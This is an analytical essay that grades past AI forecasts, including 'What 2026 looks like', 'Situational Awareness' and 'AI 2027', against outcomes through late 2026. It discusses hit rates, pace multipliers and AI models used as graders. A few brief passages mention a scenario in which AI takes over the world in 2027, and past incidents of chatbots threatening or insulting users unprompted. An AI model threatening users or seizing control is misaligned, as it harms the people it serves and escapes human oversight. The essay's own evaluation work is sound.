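A scenario can be false and still lead to a good decision. Suppose a hospital buys generators because a scenario describes national power shortages. The shortages never come, but a flood cuts off the electricity and the generators save lives. The scenario deserves credit for this only if its argument was about losing power in general. If its author argued only that the country would run out of fuel, the hospital was lucky. Even without a power cut, the purchase may have been sensible if the risk was high enough to justify the cost.

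Warnings that people heed are harder to grade, because preventing the predicted harm makes them look false. Suppose a planner warns 20 cities that their reservoirs will run dry unless they use less water. Ten cities cut their use, and one of them runs dry. Ten ignore the warning, and six of them run dry. The planner's apparent hit rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. But the warning applied only to cities that did not cut their use, and 60% of those ran dry. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about six of the cities that cut their use would have run dry had they not done so, so the warning kept about five from running dry.

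Most scenarios describe one world, so there is no comparison group. Before the oil crisis, Shell's planners urged oil-importing countries to save energy. If those countries had cut their imports enough to weaken the producers' position, there might have been no crisis, and the A scenarios would now look like a false alarm. Wack concluded in 1973 that governments would react only after the event, and he was largely right.

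Authors can abuse this argument, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that people heeded the warning. A grader should accept it only if somebody took a specific action before the danger was due, and that action was large enough, on the author's own reasoning, to prevent it. James Hansen's 1988 climate scenarios partly meet this test, because later government limits on CFCs account for some of the gap between his Scenario B and the observed temperatures.

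## AI scenarios graded claim by claim

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, started with 2022 and wrote each later year as if the earlier ones had happened as described. He said the story was as realistic as he could make it, so it counts as a best guess, though he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

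### Spicer's grades for 2022 to 2024

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Spicer graded the first three years of the story. He listed everything he could reasonably call a prediction, including "The hype is building", and spent about an hour grading the list, mostly by intuition:

| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
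| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Spicer's post gives totals of 19, 8 and 6, which don't match his yearly figures. He also reports an average correctness of 1.43 on Arb Research's scale, where 2 is right and 0 is wrong, but his yearly figures give 1.34 (47 points from 35 claims). On either figure, a little over half the claims were right. Accuracy fell each year, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before.

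Spicer also multiplied correctness by difficulty, which gave an average of 3.37 out of 10. An author who only repeated what most experts already expected, and was always right, would score 4. Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50, but Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

Another grader would have graded some of these claims differently. Spicer thought the claim that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024 was one of the story's most impressive, but Clara Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones. Spicer thought the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was among the worst, while a reader of his post thought it was exactly right.

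### The author's own review

Collier interviewed Kokotajlo about the story for the magazine *Asterisk*, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo was most pleased with two predictions. He had written that in 2025 developers would stop focusing on bigger models and make them "run longer" before answering, in what he called bureaucracies, systems in which several AI components build on each other's work, and developers did both. He had also written that the age of the AI assistant would finally arrive in 2026, and he thought it had.

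He accepted three large misses. He had expected AI propaganda to become powerful and divide the internet into rival political territories, and he told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He had also expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games such as the negotiation board game Diplomacy, but they trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

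Kokotajlo's self-assessment is more candid than Kurzweil's, but he still said the effect of propaganda might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. A grader can't give the prediction credit for an effect that nobody has observed.

Scott Alexander was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his earlier scenario, then listed exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda. Alexander had a reason to praise that scenario, because he was introducing a new one that he had written with Kokotajlo.

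### The story's version of 2026

With the year almost over, it is possible to grade the last chapter too:

| Claim about 2026 | Evidence from 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Customers pay the two leading developers over $100 billion a year | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | More than a billion people use AI | Right, but too low |
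| AI products have not yet accelerated world economic growth | No clear acceleration | Probably right |
| Nobody can convince others whether chatbots have feelings | AI companies still disagree about it | Right |
| A new chip shortage begins | There is a shortage, but the old one never ended | Half right |
| Chatbots describe their pains and political hopes, and users share the excerpts widely | Some episodes of this kind, but chatbots differ widely | Half right |
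| Assistants double as friends that play video games | AI can finish some games, but this is not a major product | Wrong |
| AI propaganda, trained on its audience's reactions, distorts politics | Little visible effect | Wrong |
| The internet splits into territories with separate software | It did not | Wrong |

Four of the nine claims were right, about the same share as for 2024. Two of those four, that growth would not speed up and that an old philosophical dispute would continue, were fairly safe predictions.

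The revenue figure comes from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI’s most important number*, published by the research group Epoch AI. They put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026.

The claim about economic growth is harder to check, but AI products are probably still too small a part of the world economy to have changed its growth much. You and Bye estimate that the whole generative AI market is around a thousandth of the world economy. Revenue is only a rough guide to AI's effect on output, so the grade is only "probably right".

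The grade for propaganda is based on what outsiders can see. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots to "nudge" people towards particular opinions. Collier thought developers had found it very hard to train subtle political nudges into their models. Kokotajlo called Collier's view plausible and doubted that any company was training in such nudges, but he added that a company doing so would make sure outsiders couldn't tell.

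The video game claim failed mainly because of cost. Kokotajlo told Collier that he hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process moving images, or how little revenue a game-playing companion would bring in. Models did become able to play video games. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

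A list of claims also leaves out whatever the author didn't mention. The same post reports that by August 2026 several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions in mathematics. The story's 2026 chapter doesn't mention mathematical research. Spicer had already noticed that the story seemed too cautious about what AI would be able to do, which a hit rate can't show.

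The story also stopped before its boldest part, in which AI takes over the world in 2027. In a later comment on his post, Kokotajlo explained that he had found his draft for that year hard to write, so he left it unfinished and published the earlier years first. He suspected that many readers who thought such events were decades away had found the published part reasonable without noticing where it was heading. A good grade for 2022 to 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about the forecast he most wanted to make.

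### Did insiders already expect this?

A forum user, Thane (2025), asked whether the best-informed people in 2021 would have found the story "somewhat-boring". If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for paying attention to the right field early, but not for seeing further than others in it. Kokotajlo replied that the predictions had seemed less wild to insiders, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the story seemed about right. He added that he knew of no better way to predict well than to notice the right things early and extrapolate from them.

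Spicer graded 35 of Kokotajlo's claims and counted 19 hits. How impressive that is depends on how likely the claims would have seemed to informed people in 2021. If they would have given each claim a 40% chance, they would have expected 14 hits, and they would see 19 or more by luck only about 6% of the time if the claims were independent. If they would have given each claim a 60% chance, they would have expected 21 hits, slightly more than he got.

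The comments from Kokotajlo's friends are weak evidence for either figure. "Seems about right" is a polite thing to say about a friend's long post, and it doesn't show how likely they thought any one claim was. Better evidence would be forecasts that other AI researchers wrote down in 2021, such as answers on forecasting websites, internal company plans or detailed objections to the story. Kokotajlo proposed a similar test when he challenged anyone who later criticised his judgment to produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021 and that turned out more accurate.

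For at least one claim, a rival estimate from the time does exist. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 better algorithms and data would cut the computing power needed to train a large model to a tenth of what it was in 2020. That is an efficiency gain of about 58% a year. He had started from the 30% in Ajeya Cotra's forecast and deliberately chose something faster, but later estimates put the true figure at about 200%. Over five years, the three rates compound very differently:

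Cotra: 1.30⁵ = 3.7-fold

Kokotajlo: 1.58⁵ = 10-fold

Later estimates: 3⁵ = 243-fold

Kokotajlo moved away from the expert forecast in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. This is only one claim, but he deserves some credit for doing more than repeating what insiders believed.

### Four graders of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He based this largely on trends measured in orders of magnitude, or tenfold changes. He expected computing power for training to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, better algorithms to add another half, and improvements such as letting models use tools to add more.

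Nathan Delisle checked these trends against public data after one year, in June 2025. Harris covered the whole essay in *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026). Edison's *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) grades three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

| Prediction | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
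|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms | Roughly on pace | Algorithms ahead | On track |
| Investment | On pace | Ahead | On track, exceeded |
| Revenue | Several months behind | Behind | Behind, no formal grade |
| Open models fall behind | Not graded | Wrong | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not graded | Unresolved | Open |
| US government AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Behind, but not yet due | Open |

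The first row supports Aschenbrenner less than it appears to, because Delisle's range for algorithmic progress was wide, from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Over four years, the low end would make training about 6 times as efficient, and the high end about 1,600 times. Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5, which gives 100 times, is inside the range, but so are much slower rates at which his argument would have failed.

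The three assessments are also not independent. Edison drew on the other two. Harris had Anthropic's Claude do the analysis and Google's Gemini criticise it. Edison also relied heavily on Claude, so an error that Claude tends to make could appear in both assessments.

In a fourth assessment, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) graded different claims and found eight confirmed and eight falsified. The falsified ones include a voluntary merger of AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. Edison included only one prediction about the government's role, a state AI project, and left it open. Dubach split the political story into several claims and marked them wrong in May 2026, although Aschenbrenner's essay allowed until 2027 or 2028 for the project itself. Aschenbrenner's hit rate is 50% on Dubach's list. On Edison's list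 it is 75%, counting only the four predictions with a verdict and treating "on track" as a hit.

### Revenue: one number, three verdicts

Aschenbrenner observed that OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months. He extrapolated that trend to an annual rate of $10 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. He presented the $100 billion as a milestone for a single large technology company, but not all of his graders read it that way.

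Delisle looked at individual companies and found that Microsoft had passed the first milestone, with $13 billion in January 2025. Harris reported a best figure of $60 billion in March 2026. That figure must have covered several companies, because You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $55 billion combined at the end of that month. One reader of Harris's post objected that a forecast within a factor of two, with three months left, was not so bad.

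In June, Edison judged revenue to be behind on every way of counting it, citing Harris's $60 billion and spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. Those numbers were already out of date. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in that same month. The verdict depends almost entirely on whose revenue the grader counts:

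| Revenue counted | Annual rate in mid-2026 | Verdict on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | $65 billion, end of July | Miss |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion, August | Hit, a month or two late |
| Whole generative AI market | $175 billion, June | Hit, with room to spare |

Even the middle row is uncertain, because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy access through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

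Neither developer had met the one-company version of Aschenbrenner's milestone by August 2026. Anthropic was at about two-thirds of the target, and You and Bye put OpenAI's annual rate at a little over $40 billion. The milestone was therefore late as he stated it, though total spending on AI grew faster than Harris's grade suggested.

### Open models and an unmet condition

Harris and Edison both marked Aschenbrenner wrong about open models, which anyone can download and run. In the chapter *Lock down the labs*, he predicted "far more divergence ahead" between the best proprietary models and open ones over the next couple of years. He expected a few American companies to have a lead equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much computing power, "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets".

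Edison estimated in mid-2026 that the best open models, which are Chinese, were three to six months behind. This can be checked against Aschenbrenner's prediction using his own trends. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, that lag equals a factor of about 1.8 to 3.2. A factor of 10 would require a lag of one year, and a factor of 100 would require two.

One commenter replied that open models were still far behind, and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage they could defend. Edison accepted that the leaders could have a real advantage even if open models did not fade, but kept the grade. Edison had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the grade. In late 2026 the best open models were still only some months behind the best public ones, though they were further behind the stronger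 models that the leading companies had not released.

It is harder to tell whether the condition was met. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Together, the two statements fit either outcome, because he could attribute a wide gap to secrecy and a narrow one to leaks. Grading them requires knowing how the Chinese companies caught up. Edison credits DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with real innovations in model design, which counts against Aschenbrenner. But Edison also finds it credible that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones. That wouldn't be a leak of algorithms, but it would mean part of the progress was borrowed. "Wrong" is the better grade for the prediction that the gap would widen. The claim about leaks remains ungraded, since successful espionage may leave no public trace.

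### AI models as graders

Harris and Edison used AI to grade a long text quickly, but neither tested how well it graded. Spicer ran such a test in 2025 with OpenAI's o3-mini. He first asked the model to find the predictions in Kokotajlo's story, where he had found 33 by hand. The model listed 29, of which he judged 23 valid, including two he had missed. It also merged separate claims, overlooked whole passages and gave some predictions the wrong year.

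The model did worse at grading. Spicer compared its grades with his own for 2022 and 2023, and they differed by an average of 0.75 on the two-point correctness scale. In his table for those years, he marked 12 claims right, 5 ambiguous and 2 wrong. A grader who marked every claim right would have differed from him by an average of (5 × 1 + 2 × 2) ÷ 19, or 0.47, and one who marked every claim ambiguous by 0.74. If the claims he compared had roughly this mix of grades, the model did no better than a grader who gave every claim the same grade.

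The model had no web access, and its training data ended in October 2023, so it often lacked the facts it needed. It also gave a confident verdict on a prediction for 2030. Spicer hoped a system with web search could reduce the gap to about 0.2.

Newer models can search and are far more capable, but the published examples show them being used to grade forecasts without testing how well they do it. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence scored ten forecasts for that year with help from Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The two models gave different answers on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish. Fable answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened. Fable also answered at first that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph request. When the human author asked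 for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

That exchange suggests that an AI grader should have to give specific evidence for each verdict before anyone accepts it. A proper test would also need several people to grade the same claims independently. If two people typically differ by 0.4 points, a model that differs from each of them by 0.4 is as good as another person, and a target of 0.2 would require more agreement than people reach among themselves.

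Those ten forecasts were also much easier to score than a story, because their author had given five of them an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. The number expected to come true by the end of the year was five (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August, two clearly had and two more arguably had.

### Predictions written to be graded

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record of this kind, though without probabilities. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Giving half credit for the partly right predictions raises the score to 57%.

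Kokotajlo's story scores 54% and 67% on the same two measures, but this doesn't make it the better forecast, because Spicer chose and worded its claims after the events. Some were as easy as "The hype is building". The annual predictions name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the forecasters say they deliberately choose unlikely events. They also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording.

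Both records are better on technology than on politics. With half credit, the annual predictions scored 75% on the AI industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment, with four predictions each. Spicer also had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims did better than his claims about society.

The annual predictions missed more because of timing than direction, according to their authors. The 2018 set included a prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The authors marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The 2023 set included a prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which also happened too late to count. A story with looser dates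 could have made both predictions and got credit for them.

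## Measuring how fast events follow a scenario: AI 2027

A hit rate treats a prediction that comes true two months late the same as one that never comes true. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they avoided this problem by calculating a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario described. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

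### The scenario and its authors' own forecasts

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that speeds up AI research. The AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable, and by 2026 they do much of the company's coding. During 2027 AI takes over coding completely, each generation of AI helps build the next, and the year ends with superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

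The team called the story its "best guess" but acknowledged that it showed only one of many possible futures. Lifland said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. He also said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

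When AI 2027 was published, its team's median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. The scenario had a superhuman coder, an AI better at coding than any human, arriving in March 2027, about 1.9 years after publication. The team's timelines model gave December 2028, about 3.7 years after publication, and Lifland's median was 2030. If all progress slowed equally, the model's date would imply 1.9 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.5, of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's would imply less than 0.4. A grade of 65% therefore means that progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland's forecast implied. This comparison is rough, since he may have expected the delays to come late.

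### Calculating the pace

SWE-bench Verified is a test made up of 500 real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and the scenario had it reaching 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Lifland and Kokotajlo keep their individual calculations in a spreadsheet, and the simplest calculation that fits their definition divides the actual gain by the predicted gain:

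(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19

So a forecast that was wrong by 10.5 percentage points gets a pace of only 19%. The error lowers the pace this much because the predicted gain was small. The pace also depends on when the grader measures it. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. If the scenario's score rose steadily over four months, it would have reached that level after 2.7 months. Actual scores took up to nine months to reach it, so the pace by then was about 30%.

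Comparing dates is easier for a quantity that grows by a percentage each year. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and $500 billion that October. In the scenario, companies reached $500 billion in June. The growth took six months instead of two, so the real pace was about a third of the scenario's. Lifland gives 44% for valuation, presumably because he used more exact dates or a different formula.

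Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each of 15 predictions, grouped the predictions into categories such as revenue and computing power, and averaged the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, and they summarised it as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven averaged 95% and the other eight 57.5%, and that there were five categories, with the four others all at 57.5%:

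By prediction: (7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.575) ÷ 15 = 0.75

By category: (0.95 + 4 × 0.575) ÷ 5 = 0.65

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the average by category because most of their uncertainty is about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies will have. This is a good reason, and averaging by category also keeps seven closely related predictions from counting as seven separate tests.

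To turn a pace into a date, they divide the time between the scenario's publication and a predicted event by the pace. The scenario's takeoff, the rapid progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence, begins at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At a pace of 65%, it would begin 1.75 ÷ 0.65, or 2.7, years after publication.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
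|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The choice of average moves the start of the takeoff by about 11 months and the end by about 18. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

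### Moving the starting point

The most important quantity in the scenario is probably "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. It also got the worst grade in February 2026, a pace of 17%. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift. One reason was a controlled trial by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools.

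An invented example shows what this does to the grade. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.10 to 1.28 during 2025. The graders later decide that it really rose from 1.00 to 1.13:

Measured from the original starting point: (1.13 − 1.10) ÷ 0.18 = 17%

Measured from the revised starting point: (1.13 − 1.00) ÷ 0.18 = 72%

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the original starting point. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that uplift had grown at roughly the expected rate from a lower level. Lifland also replied there, but he wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a pace of 83%. This was probably a slip, because the calculation he described matches Kokotajlo's explanation.

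By Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate, uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for April, so it was roughly nine months late. If it stays nine months late, AI takes over coding in autumn 2027, but if it continues at 17% of the predicted pace, that happens in 2035. With a pace multiplier, delays grow in proportion to time, which makes little sense for a delay caused by a wrong starting value.

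If uplift was one of five equally weighted categories, using the revised starting point would have raised the overall grade by 11 percentage points. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their updates on the AI Futures Project's blog, where one of them said in a discussion that the chosen method "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly. That seems right for judging the rate of progress. But readers in 2025 relied on the original estimate, so its error should still count against the scenario.

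### The graph with an error

The scenario also makes claims about the length of coding tasks that AI can handle. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an AI's "80% time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Real progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team first shared, which contained an error and showed a faster rise.

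The 1.04 figure is useful for testing the model. A grader who wants to know whether readers could trust the publication should use 0.66, which is based on what readers saw, because nobody outside the team could have relied on the correct curve before the team published it.

The target for 2026 is even less certain. The 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but the team's newer model gives about one working year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the second is about 17 times the first. One reader asked which was the prediction. Graders should use the 2025 figure, because the newer model didn't exist when the scenario appeared.

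### Claims in words

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these were very easy to get right. For example, the scenario described AI companies training their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, which they acknowledged was already true when they published it. Other predictions covered only the next few months. The scenario described agents that could book travel but struggled to attract users, which was accurate for late 2025 but hardly surprising in April.

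They also recorded misses. They put the gap between the leading American companies at 0–2 months, whereas OpenBrain led its rivals by 3–9 months in the scenario. The scenario also had no more extreme incidents like those of 2023–2024, in which chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. They listed the 2025 "MechaHitler" incident as a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it.

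Readers disputed some of the favourable grades. One objected that "frequently updated" could mean anything from every few months to every day. Another criticised the verdict that bioweapon capabilities "seem on track", which was based on OpenAI and Anthropic moving their models to higher risk levels. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and the studies behind these decisions mostly tested help for novices. This second objection is a good one, because taking precautions does not show that a model is dangerous.

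### What changed in the August regrading

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Revenue and valuations had grown quickly since February, but the method had also changed. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and began grading public and internal uplift separately.

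Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it can raise the grade without any change in the world. If five categories average 65%, removing one that scored 19% raises the average to about 77%. The February and August grades are therefore not directly comparable. A grader could solve this by publishing two grades at each update, one using the original list of predictions and one using the current list.

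The AI Futures Project said the scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey it used showed no increase in the share of Americans who consider AI important. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. It may be right, but people look for better measures mainly after a bad result. The team also recorded a clear miss in the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. This apparently has not happened. But the chapter's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

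Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded themselves fairly honestly, publishing unfavorable results that include the uplift figure and the error in their graph. But no independent person chose the 15 predictions, the categories or the uplift estimate. Outside estimates from the first year also vary. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put events "roughly one month behind the scenario". Being one month behind after six months means a pace of about 83%, so much of the disagreement between "nearly on time" and "65%" comes from how people express the delay.

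### Critics of the 65%

Second Thoughts argued that the headline figure mostly reflects benchmark scores, data centres and other things only loosely related to what AI can do in the world, and that uplift matters more. Kokotajlo answered that revenue is closely related to real capabilities and had overtaken the scenario's figures. Second Thoughts replied that revenue was enormous for such a young technology but tiny for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest, probably because businesses find AI hard to integrate. Both can be right, since the revenue figures show that the scenario was good at predicting revenue, but not that benchmark scores measure usefulness.

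Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar objection using internal figures from two companies. He calculated that the tasks AI can handle at an 80% success rate in the scenario are 111 times as long as those it handles in OpenAI's internal work, and 114 times as long as those at Google. If task length doubles every four months, a 111-fold gap equals 27 months. This is a somewhat unfair way to grade the scenario, which forecast performance on METR's tests, and those are tidier than ordinary research. But the gap does weaken the argument that an AI with a long time horizon on those tests can replace researchers.

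### People who gave numbers for the same year

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the year's results. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They are therefore a good baseline for *AI 2027*, since they shared much of its outlook. The last column of this table applies the pace multiplier to their median forecasts:

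| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
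| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The revenue row compares percentage growth, and the others compare absolute gains. Respondents overestimated the gain on SWE-bench, as *AI 2027* did, but underestimated the gains on two other benchmarks and were nearly exact on the remaining two. Grading a scenario only on SWE-bench would make AI progress in 2025 look disappointing, even though the typical benchmark in this list improved at about the expected pace.

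Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure, which Epoch AI estimates was $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* did much better. It projected revenue of $18 billion for its leading company by the end of 2025, more than the survey's forecast for three companies together. OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario's authors had seen a few more months of data, but this is still good evidence that they knew something their peers did not.

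The survey also asked for probabilities, so some answers can be scored in the usual way. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting.

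Over a longer period, most people expected progress to be slower than it was. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, or 33% to 100% of the pace they predicted. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but with events moving at 75% of its predicted pace, its error was smaller than that of many forecasters who expected much slower progress.

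### Revenue and valuation in 2026

For 2026, the scenario had the leading company reaching annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's revenue was at an annual rate of $65 billion at the end of July. If the scenario's revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later, and continues at that rate, it reaches $65 billion in about February 2027, so Anthropic was roughly seven months ahead. OpenAI, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had used for the 2025 grade, was at a little over $40 billion in August, almost exactly on schedule with the scenario's figure of about $38 billion. The scenario follows the leading company, so Anthropic is the right comparison, even though it counts revenue more generously than OpenAI does.

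Valuation is less settled. In spring 2026, Lifland thought it was about on trend because unofficial markets valued both companies at around $1 trillion, the scenario's figure for April. OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, which would have to nearly triple to reach $2.5 trillion. Lifland has also given the scenario's December figure as $3 trillion, so a grader has to choose between two targets as well as between official and unofficial prices. His estimate of the pace for valuation rose from 44% in February to about 100% within a few months. A multiplier based on a company's share price can change that fast without any change in the technology.

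### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts moved further than their estimates of the pace. During 2025 they came to expect slower progress, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought it forward to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. The August pace of 75% implied mid-2027, but Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier in response. He evidently trusted the pace multiplier less than his other methods.

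METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had redacted some of the report. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7), which they judged to be five months ahead of the scenario. Being five months ahead after 19 months means moving at about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. Nearly the same quantity had scored 17% in February.

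The scenario's figure for the end of 2026, an uplift of 1.9, isn't directly comparable to 1.7, because it covers only software research, while the 1.7 covers all AI progress, including progress from adding computing power. If software research accounts for half of progress, an uplift of 1.9 makes overall progress 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5, or 1.45, times as fast, which is less than 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less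 than 4%.

They recalculated by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate of 1.7, which treats that estimate as certain. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for an acceleration of only about 1.2. Someone who trusted the old model would update more cautiously. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely when the large acceleration is real as when it isn't, a 4% chance rises to 29%, whereas keeping only the matching runs raises it to 100%. The surprising estimate is also a reason to trust the old model less.

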